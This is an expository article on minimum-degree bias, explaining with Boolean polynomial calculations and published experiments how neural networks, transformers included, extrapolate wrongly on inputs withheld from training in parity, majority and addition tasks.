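# Minimum-degree bias as a predictor of failed extrapolation in arithmetic and logical tasks

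## Logical functions as polynomials, and what it means to withhold inputs

When the training examples for a logical or arithmetic task don't determine the answer on some inputs, a neural network often learns a function close to the simplest polynomial that fits the examples. This tendency is called minimum-degree bias. The simplest polynomial is, roughly, the one that multiplies as few input bits together as possible. The bias makes some of the network's mistakes predictable, because anyone who knows the task and which inputs were missing from training can work out the polynomial by hand and evaluate it on those inputs.

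Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, proposed the idea for the case where a single input bit stays fixed throughout training, and left other kinds of gap in the training data to later work. They were studying pointer value retrieval, a benchmark in which some input bits form an address, the address picks out a short window among the other bits, and the answer is a function of that window. In a 2023 conference paper and its longer journal version, *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2024), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues let the experimenter withhold any set of bit patterns. They were interested in arithmetic and logic, where almost any string of symbols is a valid input and a training set can easily miss whole regions of the input space. *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same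 definitions to stress-test transformers, the family of networks behind current language models.

### Bits, products and polynomials

A Boolean function takes a string of bits and returns a value. In this field it is useful to write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1 because exclusive-or then becomes multiplication, as O'Donnell points out in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. For example, the parity function reports whether a string contains an even or an odd number of 1s. Each 1 contributes a factor of −1, so the parity of three bits is the product x0x1x2, which equals +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one.

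Any function on d bits, including one with real-number outputs, is a sum of products like this, each multiplied by a coefficient. This sum is called the function's Fourier-Walsh expansion. No bit appears squared in it, because the square of +1 or −1 is 1. There are 2^d possible products, one for each subset of the bits (the empty subset gives the constant 1), and also 2^d inputs, so each function has exactly one expansion.

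The majority vote of three bits has the expansion

(x0 + x1 + x2 − x0x1x2)/2.

If all three votes are +1, this gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If two are +1 and one is −1, the sum of the votes is 1 and their product is −1, so the result is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Without the triple product to correct it, the result would be 3/2 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

The coefficient of a given product is the average, over all 2^d inputs, of the function's value times that product. Calculating it requires only the function's outputs, so the method works on a trained network as well as on a formula. The squared coefficients add up to the average of the function's squared output, which is 1 for a function with outputs ±1. Majority, for example, has four coefficients of size 1/2, whose squares add up to 1.

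### Degree and degree profile

The degree of a function is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term of its expansion. Majority of three has degree 3, x0 + x1 has degree 1, and a constant has degree 0.

Degree alone is too coarse to single out one function, so Abbe and colleagues also define a degree profile, which lists the sum of squared coefficients at each degree, from the highest degree down. Majority of three has the profile (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0), where the entries correspond to the triple product, pairs, single bits and the constant. Profiles are ordered like words in a dictionary, by the first entry from the left that differs.

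Under this ordering, any weight at degree 3, however small, counts for more than any amount of weight at degree 2. A real network is unlikely to follow this rule exactly, and the theorem that establishes it for one simple kind of model holds only in the limit of many input bits.

### Gaps in the training data

The unseen domain is the set of inputs that the experimenter withholds entirely from training and uses for testing. This is a harder test than the usual practice of setting aside a random tenth of the data, because a whole pattern is missing from training. With a random split, the training data includes inputs of the same kind as the test inputs. In the setting that Abbe and colleagues named generalization on the unseen, the network fits every input outside the unseen domain perfectly, and its score is its average error inside that domain.

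Any function that agrees with the target on every training input is an interpolator. There are infinitely many, since an interpolator can take any value on the unseen inputs, and neither the training data nor more examples from the seen region can distinguish between them. Abbe and colleagues write that "all bets are off" on the unseen domain. What the network does there depends on the biases of its architecture and training procedure.

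Polynomials show where the ambiguity comes from. Suppose x0 is a frozen bit, meaning that it has the same value, say +1, in every training example. Then 1 − x0 is zero throughout training, so adding (1 − x0) times any polynomial to the target doesn't change the fit.

The minimum-degree interpolator is the interpolator with the smallest degree profile, and minimum-degree bias is the tendency of a trained network to end near it. The definition uses the profile because several interpolators can share the lowest degree, as two small examples show. If x1 is frozen at +1 and the target is x1x2 + x1x3x4, both x1x2 + x3x4 and x2 + x3x4 fit the data and have degree 2. Only the latter is the minimum-degree interpolator, because x1x2 can be replaced by x2, which has a lower degree. If instead x0 and x1 are always equal in training and the target is x0 + x1, the function 2x0 also fits with degree 1.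 Its squared weight at that degree is 4, compared with 2 for x0 + x1, so x0 + x1 has the smaller profile.

Only one interpolator has the smallest profile. Suppose two different interpolators f and g shared it. Their average (f + g)/2 also agrees with the target on all the training data, so it is an interpolator too. For any pair of coefficients a and b, the square of their average is (a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/4, which is smaller than the average of their squares unless a = b. So at the highest degree where the coefficients of f and g differ, the averaged function has strictly less weight than either of them, and above that degree it has the same weight. Its profile is therefore smaller, which contradicts the assumption.

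To find the minimum-degree interpolator, one takes polynomials that vanish on all the training inputs, adds them to the target with unknown multipliers, and chooses the multipliers to minimize the weight at the highest degree, then at the next, and so on down. For a frozen bit, one can simply substitute the frozen value into the target's formula. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives a short proof that a minimum-degree interpolator never depends on a bit that was constant in training, since dropping that bit would lower the degree profile and leave the fit intact. The paper later uses this result against the hypothesis.

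### One example in full

Suppose the target is the parity of two bits, x0x1, and we withhold the pattern in which both bits are −1. The function x0 + x1 − 1 fits the three patterns left for training.

| x0 | x1 | In training? | Target x0x1 | x0 + x1 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 | −3 |

The polynomial (1 − x0)(1 − x1) = 1 − x0 − x1 + x0x1 is zero whenever at least one of the bits is +1, which is true of all the training data. Subtracting it from the target x0x1 therefore leaves a function of degree 1, x0 + x1 − 1, that still fits the training data. On the withheld pattern, this function gives −3 instead of +1, so the sign is wrong and the squared error is 16.

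Ma and colleagues illustrate the same situation with a square whose corners are the four patterns. A straight line can separate the three training corners correctly, but the fourth corner then falls on the wrong side. No single straight line can classify all four correctly.

Experiments usually place the two relevant bits in a longer string whose other bits have no effect on the answer. The total number of bits is the ambient dimension. With an ambient dimension of 15 there are 32,768 strings, and a quarter of them, 8,192, are withheld because they contain the missing pattern. The minimum-degree interpolator is still x0 + x1 − 1. Other interpolators could depend on the 13 irrelevant bits on the unseen strings, but they would have extra weight.

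### Leakage

A trained network may not learn the minimum-degree interpolator exactly. If the learned function is (1 − α) times the minimum-degree interpolator plus α times the true target, then α is the leakage. In the two-bit example, the minimum-degree interpolator has no x0x1 term, so α is the network's coefficient on x0x1.

The network's output on the withheld pattern is then 4α − 3. This is −3 when α = 0 and −1 when α = 1/2, so a network that has picked up half of the correct function still gives the wrong sign. The sign is correct only when α > 3/4. A network can therefore pick up almost three quarters of the correct function and still get every withheld input wrong, which makes an accuracy of zero a poor measure of how close it is to the minimum-degree interpolator.

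The value 3/4 is also the leakage of the interpolator with the smallest total squared weight, counting all coefficients equally regardless of degree. That function outputs exactly 0 on the withheld pattern. In 2022 Abbe and colleagues made the same comparison between smallest-weight and lowest-degree fits on a four-bit task with a frozen bit, where the smallest-weight fit has half the error. The hypotheses that networks prefer small coefficients and that they prefer low degree therefore lead to different numerical predictions.

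α can describe a learned function only if that function lies on the line between two given functions. For two-bit parity with one missing pattern, every interpolator that ignores the irrelevant bits lies on this line. When the unseen domain contains several patterns, a network may learn a function that is not on the line.

### Boolean influence

The size of the predicted error for a frozen bit is the bit's Boolean influence, which is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain it. For functions with outputs ±1, this equals the probability that flipping the bit on a random input changes the answer. In majority of three, x0 appears in two terms with coefficients 1/2 and −1/2, so its influence is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. This matches the fact that one vote matters only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. In parity, as O'Donnell (2021) notes, flipping any bit always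 changes the answer, so each bit has influence 1, the maximum. By his formula for the logical AND of ten bits, each bit has an influence of only 1/512.

The target can be written as g + x0h, where neither g nor h involves x0. With x0 frozen at +1, the minimum-degree interpolator is g + h, which is correct when x0 is +1 and off by 2h when x0 is −1. The average squared error on the unseen domain is therefore four times the average of h², and the average of h² is the influence of x0. The 2022 paper reports half the squared error averaged over all inputs, including seen ones. This divides the error by four, so the predicted error equals the influence. Comparisons between the two papers by Abbe and colleagues need to account for this factor of four.

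### The networks

A random features model is the easiest to analyze. It passes the input through many randomly drawn units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the bits and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Training leaves these units unchanged and adjusts only the weights used to add their outputs into the answer, which makes the model simple enough to prove a theorem about. A multilayer perceptron is a plain stack of layers in which training changes all the weights.

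A transformer represents each input position by a list of numbers. Positions exchange information through attention, in which each position takes a weighted average over others. In an encoder-only transformer, every position can attend to every other (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026), while in a causal decoder-only transformer, each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) describes this restriction, called masking, as the main architectural difference between BERT, an encoder-only language model, and the decoder-only GPT models.

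The difference between encoder-only and causally masked transformers matters for logical tasks. The encoder-only network in the 2024 experiments learns a label for each position from scratch, so all positions are alike before training, and parity of the first two bits is the same problem as parity of the last two. Under a causal mask the two problems differ, because the first position can attend only to itself while the last can attend to every position. Abbe and colleagues chose encoder-only transformers for their main experiments because their inputs have a fixed length and no natural order, and the output is a single number. That choice is sensible for bits, but it leaves open how far the results apply to GPT-like networks.

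### From a calculation to a test

A wrong answer on withheld inputs is weak evidence for minimum-degree bias, since many hypotheses predict failure there. Stronger evidence would be a trained network making the same error that we calculated from the hypothesis. In the two-bit example, this means an output near −3 and a coefficient near zero on x0x1. A network that answered −1 or 0 would also fail the task, but its answer would count against the hypothesis.

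## What the lowest-degree fit predicts for parity, majority and addition

Papers on minimum-degree bias give most of the fitted polynomials but few of the resulting errors, so any number below without a named paper is a calculation from the definitions. All errors are squared errors. Averaging over all inputs gives a lower error than averaging over the unseen domain alone, because it includes the training inputs, which are fitted perfectly.

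### A frozen bit

The simplest prediction is that a network trained with a frozen bit will answer every test input as if the bit still had its training value.

If x0 stays at +1 while a network learns the parity x0x1x2x3, the lowest-degree fit is x1x2x3. This fit has the wrong sign on every input with x0 = −1, so the squared error there is 4. In majority of three, holding x0 at +1 gives the fit (1 + x1 + x2 − x1x2)/2, which is −1 only when x1 and x2 are both −1. When x0 = −1, the correct answer is +1 only when x1 and x2 are both +1. The network should therefore be wrong whenever x1 and x2 disagree, which is half the time, so the mean squared error on the unseen half is 2, or four times x0's influence of 1/2.

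In a 2022 paper, Abbe and colleagues work through a small pointer task in which x1 is the address. The answer is x2x3 if x1 = +1, and x3x4 if x1 = −1. If x2 is always +1 in training, the lowest-degree fit gives x3 in the first case and the correct x3x4 in the second. On test inputs with x2 = −1, the network should therefore be wrong whenever the address is +1 and right whenever it is −1. A general drop in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs would not depend on the address in this way.

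Their main experiment uses a larger version. Three address bits select one of eight windows starting at positions 4 to 11, and the answer is the majority vote of the three bits in the window. The last two windows run past the end of the string, so they contain only two bits and one bit. A bit matters only if the address selects a window that contains it. Each window is selected with probability 1/8, and a bit in a selected full window has influence 1/2. Position 4 lies in one window, so its influence is 1/16. Position 5 lies in two (1/8), and positions 6 to 9 lie in three each (3/16). Because of the shortened windows, positions 10 and 11 have influences of 5/32 and 7/32. Freezing each position in turn should therefore produce errors that rise, level off, dip at position 10 and peak at position 11.

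### One withheld pattern

Suppose training omits one pattern on k bits, such as all k being −1. A frozen bit is the case k = 1. The polynomial (1 − x0)(1 − x1)…, with one factor for each of the k bits, is zero on all the training data and 2^k on the withheld pattern. Abbe and colleagues prove that using this polynomial to replace the product of all k bits with lower-degree terms, wherever the product appears in the target, gives the minimum-degree interpolator. So if the target contains this product multiplied by c, where c can be a number or involve other bits, the fit is off by 2^k times c on the withheld inputs.

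For majority of three with (x0, x1) = (−1, −1) withheld, the product x0x1 appears in the term −x0x1x2/2. Replacing x0x1 with x0 + x1 − 1 gives the fit that Abbe and colleagues state:

(x0 + x1 + 2x2 − x0x2 − x1x2)/2.

On the withheld inputs, the fit equals −1 + 2x2. The other two votes are both −1, so the correct majority is −1 for either value of x2. The fit gives +1 when x2 = +1 and −3 when x2 = −1. Both values are off by 2, but only +1 has the wrong sign.

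Accuracy on the unseen domain should therefore be 0% for one value of x2 and 100% for the other, which averages to 50%, the same as random guessing. Leakage changes the output to −1 + 2(1 − α)x2, so the wrong answers disappear once α exceeds 1/2, compared with 3/4 for two-bit parity.

The target treats the three votes alike, while the fit gives x2 a special role. Abbe and colleagues designed another task to find out whether networks prefer symmetric functions. They arrange 15 bits in a circle and add up the 15 products of three neighboring bits:

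x0x1x2 + x1x2x3 + … + x14x0x1.

The training set excludes all strings in which x0, x1 and x2 are all −1. Only one product contains all three bits, so the fit keeps the other 14 and replaces x0x1x2 with x0x1 + x1x2 + x2x0 − x0 − x1 − x2 + 1. On the withheld strings, x0x1x2 is −1 and its replacement is 7, so the network's answer should be too high by exactly 8 on each of the 4,096 strings. These strings make up one eighth of all inputs, so the mean squared error over all inputs is 64/8 = 8.

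### A missing half

A gap in the training data can also take the form of an equation. In another task from the same paper, the target is

x0x1 − 1.25x1x2 + 1.5x2x0,

and the training set contains only strings with x0x1x2 = +1. In these strings the product of any two of the three bits equals the third, so the degree-1 function x2 − 1.25x0 + 1.5x1 fits perfectly. In the unseen half, the product of any two bits is minus the third, and the fit is exactly the negative of the target.

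The error on each unseen input is therefore twice the target. The mean squared target is 1 + 1.25² + 1.5² = 4.8125, which makes the mean squared error 4 × 4.8125 = 19.25. The target is nonzero for every combination of the three bits, so the prediction always has the wrong sign.

The table compares these predictions with the interpolator of smallest total squared weight, which outputs 0 on every withheld input.

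| Target | Withheld inputs | Lowest-degree answer there | Mean squared error, unseen | Mean squared error, all inputs | Smallest-weight fit, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0x1x2x3 | x0 = −1 | the negative of the target | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| x0x1 | x0 = x1 = −1 | −3 (correct: +1) | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Majority of three | x0 = x1 = −1 | −1 + 2x2 (correct: −1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyclic sum, 15 bits | x0 = x1 = x2 = −1 | 8 too high | 64 | 8 | 15 |
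| Three weighted pairs | x0x1x2 = −1 | the negative of the target | 19.25 | 9.625 | 4.8125 |

In every row, the lowest-degree fit has a larger error than always answering 0. The hypothesis predicts that the network will give confident wrong answers. Ma and colleagues reuse the last four tasks to test modified transformers.

### Parity when training inputs contain few −1s

Researchers often ask whether a network that has learned parity on short strings can handle longer ones. They can study this with a fixed number of bits by limiting how many are −1 during training. Parity is the product of the bits, and multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so a string with few −1s resembles a short string. Suppose the target is the parity of k bits, and at most r of those bits are −1 in every training input.

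We can find the fit by writing each bit as 1 + (xi − 1) and multiplying out the parity. This gives a sum over all subsets of the k bits, where each subset contributes the product of its factors (xi − 1). A factor is −2 if its bit is −1, and 0 otherwise. On a training input, any subset of more than r bits must include a bit equal to +1, so its product is zero. We can therefore drop these subsets without changing the fit to the training data, which leaves a polynomial of degree r.

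Abbe and colleagues prove that no other polynomial of degree r or less fits the data. When k is the full number of bits, there are as many products of at most r bits as there are training inputs, so there are as many unknown coefficients as equations. For 15 bits and r = 2, both numbers are 1 + 15 + 105 = 121. Every target has a fit of degree r or less, so the equations always have a solution, and because the numbers of equations and unknowns are equal, that solution must be unique.

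The value of the fit depends only on s, the number of −1s among the k bits. The number of subsets of size i made up entirely of −1s is C(s, i), the number of ways to choose i things from s, and each such subset contributes (−2)^i. The fit is therefore

p(s) = C(s, 0) − 2C(s, 1) + 4C(s, 2) − … + (−2)^r C(s, r).

By the binomial theorem, the sum taken up to s would equal (1 − 2)^s = (−1)^s, which is the correct parity. Stopping at r changes the result only when s is greater than r.

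| Number of −1s (s) | Correct parity | Fit, r = 1 | Fit, r = 2 | Fit, r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −5 | 7 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −7 | 17 | −15 |
| 5 | −1 | −9 | 31 | −49 |

In each column the sign stops alternating at s = r, and the same is true for every r. Since p is a polynomial of degree r in s, it has at most r roots. Its values at s = 0, 1, …, r alternate between +1 and −1, starting at +1, so it has a root between each consecutive pair of these points. That makes r roots between 0 and r, so there are none at larger s and the sign doesn't change again.

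The correct parity continues to alternate as s increases, so accuracy should be 0% at s = r + 1, 100% at r + 2, 0% at r + 3, and so on. Average accuracy over all test strings would be roughly 50%, the same as random guessing, so a test of this prediction has to report accuracy separately for each s.

The outputs should also become very large. With r = 2 and 15 bits, the fit gives 391 for the string of fifteen −1s, where the correct answer is −1. Abbe and colleagues prove that the mean squared error over all inputs exceeds C(k − 1, r)². This bound comes from the fit's constant term, which has size C(k − 1, r), whereas parity has no constant term. (The last line of their published proof mistakenly has r + 1 instead of r, which contradicts the step before it.) For 15 bits and r = 2, the bound is 91² = 8,281, and adding up all the squared coefficients gives an exact error of 10,922.

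At the other extreme, r = 14, the bound is very weak. Training omits only one of the 32,768 strings. The bound guarantees an error above 1, but the fit is off by 2^15 on the missing string, so the mean squared error is 32,768.

This theorem describes a polynomial, so it explains a network's failures on longer inputs only if the network has a minimum-degree bias. The existing proofs of that bias assume conditions far from those of a 15-bit parity with no irrelevant bits.

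### Positions that training never used

The other way to make an input longer is to use more positions. Suppose a network has room for N bits but trains only on problems that use the first few, with the rest set to +1. The unused positions are then frozen bits, which the minimum-degree interpolator ignores. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this interpolator is wrong on some longer inputs whenever the target depends on a position unused in training.

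For parity, the network should output the parity of the old bits alone, which is correct only when the new positions contain an even number of −1s. With one new position, the network gets every unseen input wrong, and with many new positions it gets about half wrong. The output stays at +1 or −1, whereas in the previous case it grows into the hundreds, so the two kinds of length test need separate predictions.

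Addition works the same way if the numbers are padded with zeros to fit a fixed layout. Chen and colleagues analyze bits but note that the argument also applies to digits written in binary. They say that a model trained only on 3-digit addition may ignore all later digits.

Suppose training covers all sums of two-digit numbers, each written with three digits, such as 047 + 085 = 132. The hundreds digits of both inputs are always 0, so the lowest-degree fit doesn't depend on them. The hundreds digit of the answer varies in training, but only because of the carry from the tens column. Given 347 + 285, a network that learned this fit would therefore answer 132 instead of 632. The ones and tens digits are right, but the answer is too small by 100 times the sum of the two inputs' hundreds digits.

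Among new problems with evenly distributed hundreds digits, the hundreds digit of the answer would be right in 1 case in 11, when the two input hundreds digits add up to 10. The whole answer would still be wrong, because it would lack the 1 in the thousands place. This prediction applies when a digit position is missing from training, and would be different if a digit value were withheld instead, for example by excluding every number that contains a 7.

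The prediction also no longer holds once the training set includes even a few longer examples. The new positions then vary during training, so a function that ignores them no longer fits the data. Chen and colleagues offer this as the reason why priming, or adding a small number of long problems to training, can help so much.

### What is proved, and for which models

The main theorem concerns the random features model, in which training adjusts only the weights on a large set of fixed random units. Abbe and colleagues assume that the target and the withheld patterns involve a fixed number of bits, and that training starts with all adjustable weights at zero. They show that the learned function converges to the minimum-degree interpolator as first the number of units and then the ambient dimension d grow without limit.

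The proof uses the fact that random units express high-degree products only weakly. Each unit's random weights are typically of size 1/√d. The coefficient of a product of m bits in the unit's output depends on a product of m such weights, so its square is of order 1/d^m. The model therefore needs larger adjustable weights to build a function containing that product.

Gradient descent from zero finds the interpolator whose adjustable weights have the smallest sum of squares. For the learned polynomial, this means minimizing a penalty summed over sets T of bits. Each set adds the squared coefficient of its bits' product times a factor of order d^|T|, where |T| is the number of bits in T. At d = 15 and with the constants set to one, a unit coefficient adds 15 to the penalty for a single bit, 225 for a pair and 3,375 for a triple. These gaps widen without limit as d grows, so the penalty comes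 to rank functions in the same order as the degree profile.

The theorem also requires a suitable nonlinear function. Squaring is unsuitable because it makes single bits as hard to express as pairs. ReLU, a common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero, is only partly suitable, because its random units express products of odd degree 3 or higher more weakly than the rule above requires. If x0 is frozen, a random features model with ReLU has no clear bias toward x3x4x5 over x0x3x4x5, although it is still biased toward x1x2 over x0x1x2.

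*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) extends the analysis of random features to inputs that aren't bits. It covers a second limit, in which the number of inputs stays fixed and the random weights shrink toward zero.

For networks in which training changes every layer, the proofs cover only linear functions with one frozen bit. The only way to lower the degree there is to replace the frozen bit with a constant. Ordinary linear regression doesn't do this, because the frozen bit always equals 1, so its weight and the constant receive identical updates and each ends up with half of their total. Abbe and colleagues showed in 2022 that the expected error then matches the bit's influence when that total is zero, but not in general.

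Extra layers can remove the tie. In the 2024 paper, Abbe and colleagues prove that the frozen bit's coefficient becomes negligible in two kinds of linear network when the initial weights are small enough. The first has two fully connected layers, with a condition on the relative sizes of their initial weights, and the second has two or more layers in which each bit passes through its own chain of weights. In both, training adjusts the constant added at the output at full speed from the start, while the frozen bit acts through a product of small weights that grows slowly. By the time those weights have grown, the constant is already right, so no error remains for the frozen bit to correct. They conjecture the same for deeper fully connected linear networks.

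None of these theorems covers transformers. According to *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac, 2026), the evidence that transformers prefer the minimum-degree interpolator is limited to experiments and much simpler architectures. The paper has its own theorem about transformers and low-degree targets, but the theorem assumes an idealized training method that finds solutions with low sharpness, meaning that small changes to the weights barely affect the training error.

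Chen and colleagues analyze a drastically simplified decoder-only transformer in which attention depends only on position. Their results suggest that "lowest degree" can mean different things for different architectures. If the model has separate parameters for every position, those for unused positions get no training signal, and the model fails on longer inputs much as the fixed-bit calculation predicts. If the parameters depend only on the distance between two positions, short inputs can train the same parameters that long inputs use. The model still converges to a kind of minimum-degree interpolator, but its building blocks are now patterns that repeat across positions, and for some targets the simplest combination of these patterns is the correct function. A transformer that extends a pattern to new positions would therefore contradict the predictions above, but not necessarily the broader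 idea that it learns the simplest fit in terms of its own building blocks.

### How much leakage to expect

Real experiments use a finite d, and the penalty gives a rough idea of the leakage that results. Take two-bit parity with (−1, −1) withheld, and set all the unknown constants in the penalty to one. The learned function is (1 − α)(x0 + x1 − 1) + αx0x1, and its penalty is

(1 − α)²(2d + 1) + α²d².

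This is smallest when

α = (2d + 1)/(d + 1)².

The formula gives a leakage of 0.12 at d = 15 and 0.05 at d = 40. The output on the withheld pattern would be about −2.5 at d = 15 and −2.8 at d = 40, compared with −3 for the exact fit. The true constants depend on the nonlinear function, so the trend is more reliable than the values. The formula applies only to random features. A transformer or multilayer perceptron can change its units during training, so there is no reason to expect its leakage to shrink at this rate.

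The same calculation for the parity of k bits with one pattern withheld gives a leakage of α = 1 − (d/(d + 1))^k. At d = 15, the leakage is 0.18 for a parity of three bits. It rises to 0.62 for a parity of all 15 bits, and the learned function is then closer to the target than to the minimum-degree interpolator. So even for random features, the bias should be strong only when most of the input bits are irrelevant to the answer. None are irrelevant in a published counterexample to the hypothesis, which is an AND over every input bit.

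## Experiments that read off the learned polynomial

When the inputs are short, researchers can check these predictions term by term. They run the trained network on every possible input and calculate the learned polynomial's coefficients from the outputs. For 15-bit inputs this takes 32,768 evaluations, few enough to repeat throughout training.

Most of the evidence comes from two papers by Abbe and colleagues. The 2022 paper mainly compares the size of a network's error with the predicted size, while the 2024 paper focuses on the coefficients of the learned polynomial.

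### Freezing one bit at a time

Zhang, Raghu and colleagues introduced the pointer benchmark in *Pointer Value Retrieval* (2021) to test whether networks reason or rely on having seen similar examples. The original inputs were images of handwritten digits, and the hardest tests kept certain digit strings out of the windows during training. In 2022 Abbe and colleagues simplified the benchmark by replacing the images with bits. Instead of withholding a string, they fixed a single bit at +1 during training and let it vary during testing.

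The four-bit pointer task from the previous section shows what there is to read off. Its target is

(x2x3 + x3x4 + x1x2x3 − x1x3x4)/2.

If x2 is always +1 in training, x2x3 and x3 are the same thing. The network could put the weight of 1/2 on either of them or divide it between them, and the training loss would be equally low. The same goes for every other term, with and without x2. A network with a minimum-degree bias puts all the weight on the versions without x2, and its error is then 1/2, which is x2's influence. Dividing every weight equally gives an error of 1/4. (These are the 2022 paper's units: half the squared error, averaged over all inputs.)

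The main experiment used the 11-bit pointer task, with three address bits and a majority vote over windows of three. Abbe and colleagues froze each of positions 4 to 11 in turn and trained each network 40 times per position. They tested a multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers, a 12-layer transformer and a 12-layer MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with small perceptrons that mix information across positions. The perceptron's and transformer's errors stayed close to the influence of the frozen position in every case, while the Mixer's errors followed the same trend with an offset.

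A larger version has four address bits and 20 bits in total, and the windows wrap around the end of the string. Abbe and colleagues ran each case 20 times.

| Function of the window | Window size | Influence (predicted error) | Perceptron | Transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.118 |
| Parity | 3 | 0.1875 | 0.206 | 0.198 | 0.329 |
| Majority | 3 | 0.0938 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.194 |
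| Majority | 4 | 0.0469 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.094 |

The perceptron and the transformer are within 10% of the prediction in all four rows. The results also count against the rival hypothesis of smallest total weight. Under that hypothesis, a network would output 0 whenever the frozen bit was −1, so its error would be 0.25 in each of the first three rows. The measured errors instead vary with the function, as the influence does.

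Most of the small discrepancies are upward, and some may come from imperfect training. In a related set of 11-bit tasks, the perceptron and the Mixer couldn't fully learn the parity of a four-bit window. Their error was between 0.05 and 0.10 even on the kind of inputs they had trained on.

### Why the size of the error isn't enough

Leakage doesn't explain the Mixer's extra error, because leakage reduces error. If the learned function lies between the minimum-degree interpolator and the target, the error is (1 − α)² times the influence, where α is the leakage, so any α between 0 and 1 makes the error smaller. A network that fits the training data can do worse than the prediction only if it uses the frozen bit in ways that the target doesn't.

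For example, suppose a network attaches the frozen bit to a share β of every term, including terms where it doesn't belong. For a target with outputs ±1 and a frozen bit of influence I, the error is

(1 − β)²I + β²(1 − I).

This equals I when β = 0, as expected, but also when β = 2I. In the parity row of the table, a network with β = 0.375 would have an error of 0.1875 without being near the minimum-degree interpolator, so a match between error and influence is good evidence only if the coefficients also agree.

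Abbe and colleagues checked some of the coefficients on the 11-bit task with x6 frozen. In the target, the x6 term has a coefficient of 0.1875. A network can replace that term with a constant of 0.1875, which has a lower degree. The perceptron and the transformer mostly did this, and they also favored the versions without x6 for the other terms the paper plots. The Mixer learned the constant and the x6 term to about the same extent, so its larger error reflects a weaker preference for low degree.

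The perceptron and the transformer also learned the low-degree terms first. Similarly, *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) reports that small BERT-like and GPT-like models trained on text learn interactions among few words before interactions among many. The paper measures this by testing the models on simplified copies of the data. Because this result concerns the order of learning, we can't infer from it what such models do with withheld inputs.

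### Targets without a pointer

Pointer tasks treat every window alike, so Abbe and colleagues also tried two targets without this symmetry. One is a weighted sum of neighboring pairs,

x1x2 + 2x2x3 + 3x3x4 + … + 10x10x11.

The influences here range from 1 for x1 to 181 for x10, and the perceptron and the transformer again matched them well.

The other target is a staircase, in which each term adds one more bit to the product before it:

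x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + … + x1x2…x14.

On this target, only the perceptron's error stayed close to the influence. The transformer's error had an offset, and its coefficients with x8 frozen showed a weaker preference for low degree. The staircase has no irrelevant bits and includes products of up to 14 bits, so it is far from the conditions of the random features theorem, although that doesn't explain why the perceptron still matched. Masking may also be a factor, since a later experiment showed that a causal mask can weaken the bias. The paper describes its transformer as decoder-only, but also as the design behind vision transformers, which normally have no causal mask, so it is unclear whether this transformer used one.

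Abbe and colleagues trained linear networks on the target 1 + 2x1 − 3x2 + … + 12x11 with x11 frozen. The minimum-degree interpolator has an error of 12² = 144, the influence of x11. Ordinary linear regression has an error of only 30.25 because it divides the combined weight of 13 equally between the constant and x11. Adding layers or making the initial weights smaller raised the networks' error from 30.25 toward 144, so deeper networks extrapolated worse.

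In the 2024 paper, Abbe and colleagues examine where the constant comes from in a four-layer linear network. They report that as the initial weights shrink, the contributions of the earlier layers go to zero and the constant added at the last layer accounts for nearly all of the total. This supports their conjecture that deep linear networks ignore a frozen bit, which they have proved only for simpler cases.

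### Reading coefficients on 15 bits

The 2024 experiments withhold patterns as well as single bits. The three main targets are the weighted pairs, two-bit parity and the cyclic sum, all on 15 bits and with the gaps described in the previous section. Training used every permitted string (16,384 for the weighted pairs, 24,576 for two-bit parity and 28,672 for the cyclic sum), so no error can come from an unlucky sample of the seen region. Each result is an average over ten random seeds.

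The transformer was a 12-layer encoder with learned position labels. Abbe and colleagues compared it with three other models: a random features model with 8,192 units, the same kind of perceptron as before, and a mean-field network. A mean-field network has one very wide hidden layer, here with 65,536 units, and outputs the average of the units' contributions. With this averaging, training changes the units substantially, unlike in a random features model.

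The minimum-degree interpolator lacks the three pairs in the first target, x0x1 in the second and x0x1x2 in the third. In the transformer and the random features model, the coefficients of all these terms ended close to zero, and the weight went to the lower-degree replacements. The perceptron and the mean-field network also learned the replacements but kept a noticeable share of the original terms.

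For the cyclic sum, the paper also gives the transformer's error, 8.14 with a standard deviation of 0.9 across seeds. The exact minimum-degree interpolator has an error of 8 when averaged over all inputs. A leakage of 0.1 would have lowered this to about 6.5, so the transformer's average leakage was probably smaller than that. The error also depends on all the coefficients that the paper doesn't plot, so it would be unlikely to be this close to 8 if the network had put substantial weight on irrelevant products.

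This kind of evidence identifies the function that a network has learned, which an accuracy score can't do. But the method depends on some features of the setup. The network outputs a real number and trains on squared error, so it can answer −3. A network that chooses among ten digits can't, and its errors need a different measure. All strings have the same length, so the coefficients refer to a fixed set of positions. The main comparisons also cover only four targets (the fourth is majority of three), none with a degree above 3. How often the bias appears across logical functions in general is still unknown.

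### More irrelevant bits

According to the random features theorem, the bias strengthens as the number of input bits grows. To test this, Abbe and colleagues placed two-bit parity in 40-bit strings. Over 800 billion strings of that length are permitted, so they trained on a random sample of 2^15 (32,768) and estimated the coefficients from a sample of the same size. The estimates should be accurate to about 0.01, enough to detect all but the smallest leakage.

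They also trained all four networks on the majority of three bits out of 40, again withholding the strings in which the first two of those three are both −1.

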